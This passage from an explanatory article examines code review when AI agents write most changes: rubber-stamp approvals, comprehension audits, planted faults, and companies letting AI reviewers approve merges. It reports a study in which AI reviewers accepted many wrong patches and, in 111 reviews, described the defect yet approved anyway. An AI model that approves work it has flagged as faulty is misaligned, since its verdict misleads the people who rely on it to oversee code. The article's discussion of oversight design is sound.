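| Live walkthrough | False confidence, fear of asking | Indirect: psychology and small focus groups | 30 |
| Named reviewer | Unclear ownership, missing knowledge | Moderate for useful comments, but only from correlations | 0 if she replaces another reviewer |
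| Senior approval | Missing experience | Weak: reported practice without results | 50 to 180 for a second full reading |

A team that adopted all of these rules would add to its reviewers' workload. Even 15 extra minutes per change, at 50 changes a week, comes to 12.5 hours, as much as the shop's developers spent on all their reviewing before AI doubled their output. Reviewers with so little time would probably start ticking boxes and pasting in summaries.

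For ordinary changes, the shop could require one purpose per pull request and a description that the submitter can defend, since most of that work falls on him. For payment changes, it could also name a reviewer and require her and the submitter to agree in writing on what happens in one risky case. That rule should apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The submitter of the retry rewrite would then have to say which key the second request carries after a lost reply, and the reviewer would have to check his answer against the code.

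## How can a team find out whether its approvals are real?

A team can learn most by asking reviewers to explain a few changes they recently approved, and by planting known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. Review records are easier to use but provide much weaker evidence. They can show that an approval came too quickly for anyone to have read the code, but they can't show that someone did read it. All of these checks become unreliable if managers turn them into targets or use them to punish people, because reviewers then have a reason to look careful and hide their confusion.

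### Approvals that came too quickly

Suppose the payment reviewer approved the 600-line retry rewrite four minutes after the submitter opened the pull request. If she had not seen the code before, she would have had to read at least 150 lines a minute, or 9,000 an hour, to read it all.

A team can compare its approval times with the reading speeds in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Based on 2,500 reviews at Cisco, the article advises against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and says that someone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. The maker of Cisco's review tool ran the study and inferred the upper limit from how few defects reviewers found, not from watching them. But at 1,000 lines an hour the rewrite would take 36 minutes to read, so a four-minute approval is suspicious even if the limit is much too low.

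The approval may have an innocent explanation. The reviewer may have sat beside the submitter while he worked on the code with the agent, or read a draft the day before. She may have been approving a small fix to a version she had already reviewed. Most of the 600 lines may belong to a file that only moved to another folder. The team should ask her about the approval before concluding anything.

Flagging approvals that come too fast will also miss most rubber stamps. Among 77,949 merged pull requests, Reviewsaur found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff. They affected less than 1% of the pull requests, even if each was on a different one. If a change waits overnight and the reviewer then approves it in ten seconds, the check misses it because the record shows many hours between opening and approval.

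Meta's Eyeball Time metric excludes the time a diff spends waiting for review, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewer understood the diff. A reviewer can have it on her screen while she reads her email, or look at every line without following any of them.

Even detailed records have this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze, heart signals and computer activity of 36 people who were programming with an AI agent. The agent sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automated checks, and participants often missed the faults while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not expose the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. They were supervising an agent, not reviewing a colleague's pull request, but a reviewer could just as easily spend a long time on the wrong checks.

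### Do comments reveal a tired reviewer?

If reviewers stop thinking about what they read, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive, and software could check for that. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this on 10,104 inline comments by the reviewers described earlier, whose approval rates rose. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether they included a question or a proposed action.

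Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of the four measures of those comments declined steadily. In the first tenth of reviewers' histories, 73% of comments contained a question or proposal, compared with 71% in the last tenth. Average comment length stayed at about 17.5 words.

The researchers then tried sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They trained a classifier to predict whether five of a reviewer's comments came from the earlier or later half of that person's comments. It scored 0.74 on F1, compared with 0.71 for always predicting "late". F1 combines the share of late groups that a classifier finds with the share of its "late" predictions that are correct.

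The rates they report imply roughly these results for 100 groups of comments:

| | Classifier says "late" | Classifier says "early" |
|---|---|---|
| 55 groups really from the later half | 49 | 6 |
| 45 groups really from the earlier half | 28 | 17 |

The classifier is right about 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "late", but it mislabels most of the early groups. Some of its correct labels may also be trivial, because it compares each group with the reviewer's first five comments, and the earliest groups probably contain some of those comments.

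"Late" refers only to a comment's position in the sequence. A reviewer who moves from the login page to payments will write about different things, no matter how carefully she reads. Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest using the change in a reviewer's embeddings to monitor habituation, but they had no independent evidence of which reviewers had become less careful. A team that did this could question reviewers just because their work had changed.

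Comment language didn't give an early warning either. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, with little sign of the reverse. Comment analysis also can't assess an approval that has no comments. On this evidence, a team should not rely on software to judge from comments whether a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

### Asking a reviewer to explain an approved change

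Questioning people about their work can test their understanding directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that develop AI. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis, and they must answer without AI. If they do badly, work on that piece stops until they fix the problem. Nobody has to know everything, but someone in the group must understand each important part. There are no results to judge the proposal by.

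A software team could run a much smaller version. Each week, someone picks two approved changes at random and meets each reviewer for 15 minutes. For the retry rewrite, the first question could be, "The provider charges the card, but its reply never arrives. What happens next?" The reviewer answers from memory, then opens the code and shows where it happens.

If a reviewer can explain a change only after studying the code again, she can understand it but may not have understood it when she approved it. If she can't explain it at all, she may have forgotten it or be nervous. The team should therefore talk to her within a day or two of the approval, with little notice, so she has no time to prepare.

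Checking a sample takes little time, unlike a check before every merge. Two conversations a week take an hour of working time, plus the time the questioner needs to learn enough about each change to judge the answers. The questioner can save time by preparing one risky case instead of reading all 600 lines. The team should keep the random sample separate from changes it picks because they look suspicious, or the results won't be representative of its ordinary approvals.

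Knowing that any change might be picked for a conversation may also make people more careful with the changes that aren't picked. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

### Planting faults on purpose

A team can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by using seeded defects, which are faults that someone plants in a change and records in advance. A conversation with the reviewer won't show this, because the questioner may not know about the missed faults either. Software engineers have used planted faults since the 1970s to measure how well testing works.

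Published examples of planting bugs to test code reviewers seem to be rare. The blog post *Bugging Your Code Reviews* (2008) tells authors to back up their code, flip a coin to decide whether to add one bug or two, write down what they added, and send the code for review. If the reviewer approves the code without noticing the bugs, it needs another review. The post reports no catch rates. Its method relies on the written notes to keep the bugs out of the finished program, which is risky if a forgotten note could lead to customers paying twice.

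A safer procedure would be:

1. With the submitter's agreement, a senior developer copies a change that is waiting for review. Before adding a fault, she sets the server to refuse to merge or release the copy, whatever approvals it receives.
2. She plants one fault, checks that the automated tests still pass, and records the faulty line in a private log.
3. The reviewer receives the copy as an ordinary pull request.
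4. As soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, the senior developer tells her about the fault and deletes the copy.
5. The original change gets its own approval. If the reviewer missed the fault, someone reads the original again.

The team also needs a second safeguard, such as a check that blocks any release containing a line from the log, because another developer or an AI agent working in the same codebase could copy the faulty line elsewhere while the test is running.

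The share of planted faults that reviewers catch depends largely on which faults the team chooses. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers missed only seven errors, all places where he had deleted information. Human reviewers may miss different things, but a team that plants only wrong lines won't learn whether its reviewers notice missing ones. Faults from the team's own past incidents are probably the most realistic.

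The team should also count false alarms on code without planted faults, since a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted fault. The experts in *EduPanel* wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. A question about the faulty line should count as a catch, even if the reviewer hasn't identified the fault.

Staff should know about the policy before it starts, including roughly how often the team plants faults, who keeps the log and who sees the results, but they shouldn't know which changes contain faults. Reviewers may read more carefully because they expect a test, so the catch rate may overstate how careful they would be if the team weren't planting faults.

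### How much 20 planted faults can tell you

Suppose the shop plants 20 faults over several months and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. With so few, luck has a large effect. A 95% interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

| Faults caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

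If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, that would be fairly good evidence that they miss a substantial share of faults like these, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly two thirds. That range accounts only for chance, not for planted faults being easier or harder to spot than real ones.

The shop can't use the results to rank its five developers, as the first row shows. Each would see only about four faults, so a developer who caught two could be an excellent reviewer or a very poor one.

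Measuring improvement takes even more planted faults. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the shop would need to plant about 80 faults before changing its practice and about 80 after. At one a week, that would take about three years. A large company could finish sooner by combining results from many teams.

### How airports do it

Airports run a test like this on a far larger scale. Bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that security officers would otherwise hardly ever learn whether they could spot one. Many airports therefore use software that adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, then shows the officer whether they noticed it. In Europe, officers who score below a minimum must often take further training and pass a test before they return to screening.

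*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport caught 88% of these projected threat images on average. But when 51 officers rated a sample, they judged about 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. An image might show a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Officers could learn to look for such oddities instead of weapons, and their scores would then overstate how well they detect real threats.

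Code reviewers could do the same if every planted fault were, say, a plus sign that should be a minus. *Bugging Your Code Reviews* treats learning the usual types of fault as a benefit, because programmers also make those mistakes by accident. But a reviewer who is searching for wrong signs may check less carefully where the payment key comes from.

Planting faults might reduce complacency, because it makes faults less rare and gives reviewers prompt feedback when they miss one. Airports can reuse each recorded image of a weapon hundreds of times a year, but a software team has to fit each fault to a particular change, so it will probably never plant enough to have the same effect.

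### Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs

In their study of habituation, Yu and colleagues suggested two measures that they did not test: rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's changes, and having a second person inspect changes when one reviewer has approved many in a row.

Rotation makes most sense where one person does most of the reviewing. Doğan and Tüzün found that 30.5% of the regular contributors to four open-source projects had a "review buddy", one person who reviewed at least half of their changes, compared with 5.1% in four other projects. Rotation can spread exposure to AI-written code more evenly, but it can't reduce the total. If agents write nearly all of the shop's 50 weekly changes, its five developers will still review an average of about ten each.

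Rotating reviewers can also separate them from the code and colleagues they know. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews from the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, which is an argument against rotation. However, they were less likely to catch it if they had done many reviews in total, which supports spreading reviews among more people. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes older research by Porter and others in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and changes to the review process made little difference.

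The closest trial was at Meta, where Rigby, Rogers and Suskin tested a system that recommended reviewers with less work to do. The 28,000 code authors in the trial chose these reviewers when the reviewers had reasonable expertise, but often passed over the top suggestion. Review time didn't change. The trial did not test whether new reviewers catch more faults. For payment code, the shop would do better to rotate among two or three people who know it than among everyone.

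A long run of approvals is, by itself, weak evidence of carelessness. Reviewsaur found that reviewers formally requested changes on one in 23 merged pull requests. If that rate applied equally to every change, 20 changes in a row would get no such request about 41% of the time. The team could respond to a long run by choosing an extra change to discuss.

### When reviewers start working for the score

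Reviewers can improve their scores on any of these measures without understanding more of the code they approve. They can leave a diff open without reading it to meet a minimum review time, suggest new variable names to raise their comment count, or request a trivial change to end a run of approvals. They can also warn each other about a planted fault, or memorise an AI's summary before a conversation about the change.

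Punishment also makes it risky to admit confusion. Suppose a manager counts failed explanations and missed faults in the payment reviewer's appraisal. If the reviewer marks a line as "not understood", she gives the manager another reason to doubt her and perhaps to question her about other changes. She would be safer approving the change quietly and hoping that nobody picks it for a check. The promise not to hold such admissions against her would then offer little protection, even if the manager kept it.

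A practitioner surveyed by Doğan and Tüzün said his company considers lax approvals in promotion decisions. That may make some reviewers more careful, but a company can see only the signs of a lax approval, so it also rewards people who are good at avoiding those signs.

A failed check should lead mostly to another look at the change rather than to consequences for the reviewer. If a reviewer can't explain the retry code she approved, someone reads it again before it causes more trouble, and the team asks whether she lacked time, knowledge or a clear description of the change. The team publishes only combined catch rates for planted faults, and the person who keeps the log of those faults does not write appraisals.

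A manager may still have to deal with someone who repeatedly approves hundreds of lines in seconds and has no explanation. The manager can talk to that person about those particular approvals without scoring everyone else.

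## Does every AI-written change need a person's approval?

AI-written changes probably don't all need a person's approval. It is worth the time for a person to read a change carefully when a fault would be serious or hard to undo, but many AI-written changes are small and easy to reverse. Several teams already merge such changes on an AI reviewer's approval and report few problems, though they chose the safer changes and judged the results themselves. But AI reviewers miss faults in code that looks plausible. In a November 2026 experiment, they accepted at least 45% of the patches that were wrong by a strict standard.

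### What an empty approval costs

Suppose the shop had no approval rule and the submitter merged the retry rewrite as soon as the tests passed. The shop would still charge some customers twice, as it does after the reviewer approves code she has not understood. But the change would not have waited hours for her, and the on-call engineer would go straight to the submitter instead of seeing a second name in the history and assuming that someone had checked the payment logic. The submitter might also have read the code more closely, knowing that nobody would read it after him.

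Dropping the approval requirement may lose very little when overloaded reviewers are the ones giving approval, though it looks reckless compared with careful review. At the company that doubled its output, for instance, the revert rate did not rise as people commented on a smaller share of changes.

Reviewers who read carefully also can't keep up with agents. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) guesses that people average about two one-hour sessions of careful reading a day, and concludes that AI coding tools can't save much time if people really review the output.

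Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, responds to the same shortage by no longer reading the code. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program, but agents write the code and its tests, and different AI models review it. For a live football score service, Martin would check that the scores match what is happening on the field and that no passwords leak, without looking at any function. Martin accepts that this means a little more downtime and that people lose what they used to learn from review.

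AI reviewers don't get tired, and they read changes that people only glance at. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of reviewing agents. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and the number of comments doesn't show how many faults it misses.

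Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective analysis, which found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a real gain, though the other two thirds would have remained in the code.

Finally, a team can release a change to a few customers first and reverse it if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from a crash, which people notice quickly. It would help less with the double charge, because customers may take weeks to complain.

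### Teams that merge without a second person

Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a team that requires only an AI tool's approval to merge. Everyone is still notified of every pull request, and a person still reviews every change to the data model or to the interfaces that other programs use, because mistakes there are hardest to reverse. For other non-trivial changes, the author decides whether to wait for a colleague's review. The team also agreed to improve its automated tests, some of which were unreliable.

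The policy was less than a week old at the time, so there were no results yet. Its weak point is probably that the author decides whether to wait. The submitter of the retry rewrite thought his change was fine, so he would have had no reason to wait.

A narrower version gives this freedom only to code owners, the people who can already approve changes to a particular part of the code. InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* reports Artie Shevchenko's proposal to let owners merge their own changes after an AI review, as long as they notify the other owners. This gives people a reason to become owners. But if most of a team are not owners, the few owners will still spend their time reviewing everyone else's changes, so Shevchenko thinks the policy works only in small teams.

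PyTorch has adopted much the same rule. PyTorch (2026) planned an open-source version of Meta's RADAR that would approve changes only from maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files. The system, GreenLight, now lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' own pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

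PyTorch set the limit because the scheme depends on trusting the author. That works well if the owner wrote the change or has read it closely. An owner who skims an agent's work has the same expertise but hasn't applied it. If the submitter of the retry rewrite had been an owner of the payment code, the rule would have let him merge it with only an AI's approval.

Other companies have published figures:

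- Vercel, which hosts websites, has an agent that reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest codebase without a human reviewer. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.
- Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents from its first 500 AI-approved pull requests, and its merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, according to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*.
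- Intercom, which makes customer service software, approves more than 19% of its pull requests automatically. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* relays Intercom's finding that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones.

The time savings are believable, since a change that doesn't wait for a person should merge sooner. The safety figures are weaker evidence. Customer.io would have had roughly a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 500 changes even if the true rate were 0.6%, or about one in 170. Intercom's developers may give agents the easier tasks, which would lower the revert rate of AI-written code regardless of who approved it.

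Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that every one of its past outages came from a change a person had approved. This shows that human approval doesn't prevent outages. But if people approved nearly every change before the new policy, nearly every outage would have followed a human approval, however good the reviewers were.

### How AI companies review their own code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. When the company announced its reviewing agents earlier that year, it said they would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". But by October, the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was merging some changes without a person's approval.

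*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which some changes can merge without a person's approval. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first one's work. After the pull request opens, more agents look for bugs and security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts changes by risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve each one. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's own staff use new features first, and the team can switch them off quickly.

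The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. It tracks reverts and incidents to check that saving time on review doesn't create more repair work. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more changes in total, which is a good result for twice the output. The models and the other checks may have improved during those months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reducing human review.

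One team at OpenAI went further and made human review of pull requests optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote all of the team's product, about a million lines of code, and that agents do almost all of the reviewing. Few checks can block a merge, because the team finds that it loses more by waiting than by correcting mistakes.

This was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, so a fault did much less harm than it would in a payment system. Lopopolo warns that the approach depends on heavy investment in that particular codebase and that nobody knows whether its design will stay coherent over years. Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they automated that work too.

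OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every internal pull request. The company tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss somewhat more faults, because it believed people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. That is sensible when the AI assists a human reviewer, but a team that removes the human reviewer may want to catch more faults and accept more false alarms.

### AI reviewers miss plausible faults too

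Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on code that, like the retry rewrite, looks right and passes its tests. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the original tests for the problem they were meant to fix, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, usually because they failed a stronger set of tests.

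Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run tests of their own. The table gives the number of the 55 wrong patches that each one accepted:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 12 cents |
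| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | Under 1 cent |

The reviewers seldom rejected correct patches. Opus rejected two of the 35 at every setting, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most, seven.

The strict standard may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting the patch could be defensible. A language model made that judgment, and no person confirmed it. The bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of them. Six is far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the reviewers probably do better on clear faults than the table suggests.

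In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but approved the patch anyway. An AI reviewer might similarly remark that every retry now gets a new key, and still approve the rewrite. Someone who knows payments would immediately see the problem from that remark, but a system that uses only the verdict would discard it.

Adding a second AI review has limited benefit because the reviewers often miss the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort missed 26 and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were unrelated, about 13 patches would have got past both, but 21 did. Opus also gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed twice.

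Review tools from different companies may overlap less in what they flag. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that an engineer ran four commercial tools on 146 pull requests, and 93.4% of the places flagged were flagged by only one tool. This is a good reason to use more than one tool, but some of those findings may have been false alarms, and the count leaves out faults that all four missed.

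Shen and colleagues did not test people on the same patches, so their study can't show whether a person would have done better. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of AI review, which makes the unflattering result a little more credible. The result is a serious objection to treating AI approval as proof that code is correct, but a weaker one to replacing a human reviewer who would have approved the code without understanding it.

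### Who will understand the code later?

A team that stops reading its changes may keep its software working but gradually lose the ability to repair it. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. Osmani, who later co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, argues that the usual measures don't reveal this, since tests can pass and output can rise while the gap grows.

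Osmani describes a student team that, by the seventh week of its project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. Nobody could explain why the team had designed the system as it had. Osmani also cites a trial in which 52 engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not. The trial tested people writing code, so it doesn't measure how much reviewers learn from reading it.

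This is a strong argument for having a second person understand important code, but not for requiring a second person's approval. Approval without understanding does not reduce comprehension debt, and it makes the debt harder to see. Two people could have repaired the payment rewrite later if the reviewer had read it properly, but because she rubber-stamped it, perhaps nobody can.

The loss also depends on the change, since a second person learns little from watching an agent remove code that no longer runs. Adams and colleagues considered this loss at Meta and judged that the benefits currently outweigh it, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They expect the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more. A team could also spread knowledge by having someone explain one part of the system to the others each week, and might learn more from that than from many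 hurried reviews.

Some organisations must follow rules that require a second person. Of the rules described earlier, SLSA's top level requires two humans, while guidance on the card industry's standard allows automated code review. A team should therefore read each rule it must follow before assuming that auditors do or don't require a human reviewer. Meta doesn't use RADAR on code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, but this precaution doesn't show that the law requires human review.

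### When reading pays for itself

A careful reading is worth the reviewer's time when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the value of that time. A team can estimate the expected loss prevented by multiplying the probability that the change contains a serious fault, the probability that the reviewer catches it, and the damage the fault would do if she missed it.

Suppose 5% of the shop's changes contain a serious fault, a careful reviewer catches 40% of those faults, and each one that gets through costs $5,000. The expected benefit of reading a change is 0.05 × 0.40 × $5,000, or $100. If the reading takes 45 minutes at $100 an hour, it costs $75 and is worth doing.

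If the reviewer is so tired or rushed that she catches only 2% of the faults, the benefit falls to $5. If she still spends 45 minutes on the diff, the shop loses $70. If she clicks approve after one minute, her time costs less than $2, so on these figures alone the approval is worth keeping. The case against empty approvals therefore rests mostly on harms this calculation leaves out, such as the hours the change waits and the mistaken belief that someone has checked it.

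The loss makes the biggest difference. All of these rows assume the same 5% chance of a fault:

| Loss if the fault gets through | Benefit if the reviewer catches 40% | Benefit if she catches 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $0.50 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $5 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $500 |

At a 40% catch rate, a $75 reading is worth the money once the potential loss exceeds $3,750. The payment rewrite is longer and would take three hours to read carefully, at a cost of $300. But if refunds, bank fees and lost customers could cost the shop $50,000, the expected benefit is $1,000, so the reading is still worthwhile. Spending three hours reviewing the layout of an internal report would be a waste.

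An AI reviewer can remove some faults before a person reads the change. If it catches half of them, the chance that a fault remains falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the benefit of the person's reading falls from $100 to $50, less than the $75 it costs. This assumes the person is just as good at finding the faults that remain. If the AI reviewer has removed the easy ones, the person will catch a smaller share of the rest, and the benefit will fall further. It will fall less if the person notices different faults from the AI reviewer, as someone who knows payments might.

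The AI review itself is easy to justify on these figures. Catching half the faults is worth $125 per change, while Anthropic's multi-agent reviews generally average $15 to $25 and the single reviews in the Django experiment cost cents.

This calculation leaves out what the reviewer learns. If the team values that at $30 per change, a reading with a $50 benefit is worth $80, which is enough to cover its cost. The calculation also omits time lost to false alarms, the cost of delay, and any extra care authors take because they expect a reader. The inputs are guesses until the team measures its own catch rate, for example by planting faults.

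### Sorting changes by risk

The calculation explains why most of these companies sort their changes instead of treating them all alike. As an example of how well Meta's risk score can do this, Adams and colleagues say the riskiest 10% of changes might include 60% of those that cause production incidents. Suppose 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The 1,000 riskiest would then contain 30 of them, and the other 9,000 would contain 20. A change in the riskiest group would be over 13 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the rest. But if nobody reads the rest, the team relies on its other checks to stop those 20.

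Meta uses several safeguards when it lets changes merge without a person's prior approval. If a language model generated the change, an AI reviewer must rate its confidence at least eight out of ten and find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests. Approved changes from automated sources wait before they merge, so that a person can still object. Among changes that developers submit, only the lowest-risk 5% qualify by default, and people review some of those after they merge.

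Smaller teams can sort changes by the part of the code they affect. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a file in which a team sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve instead. If several rules cover one pull request, the strictest applies. Osmani recommends sorting by risk rather than by whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A small configuration change would get an automatic check and a glance, while a payment change would get tests, two different AI reviewers and a person responsible for that system.

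For the shop, the part of the code a change touches is a safer guide to whether it needs a person's approval than the size of the change, because a change that only moved the payment key would be tiny but would still need review. Someone who knows payments could more easily read every payment change if she no longer had to approve wording changes on the help pages.
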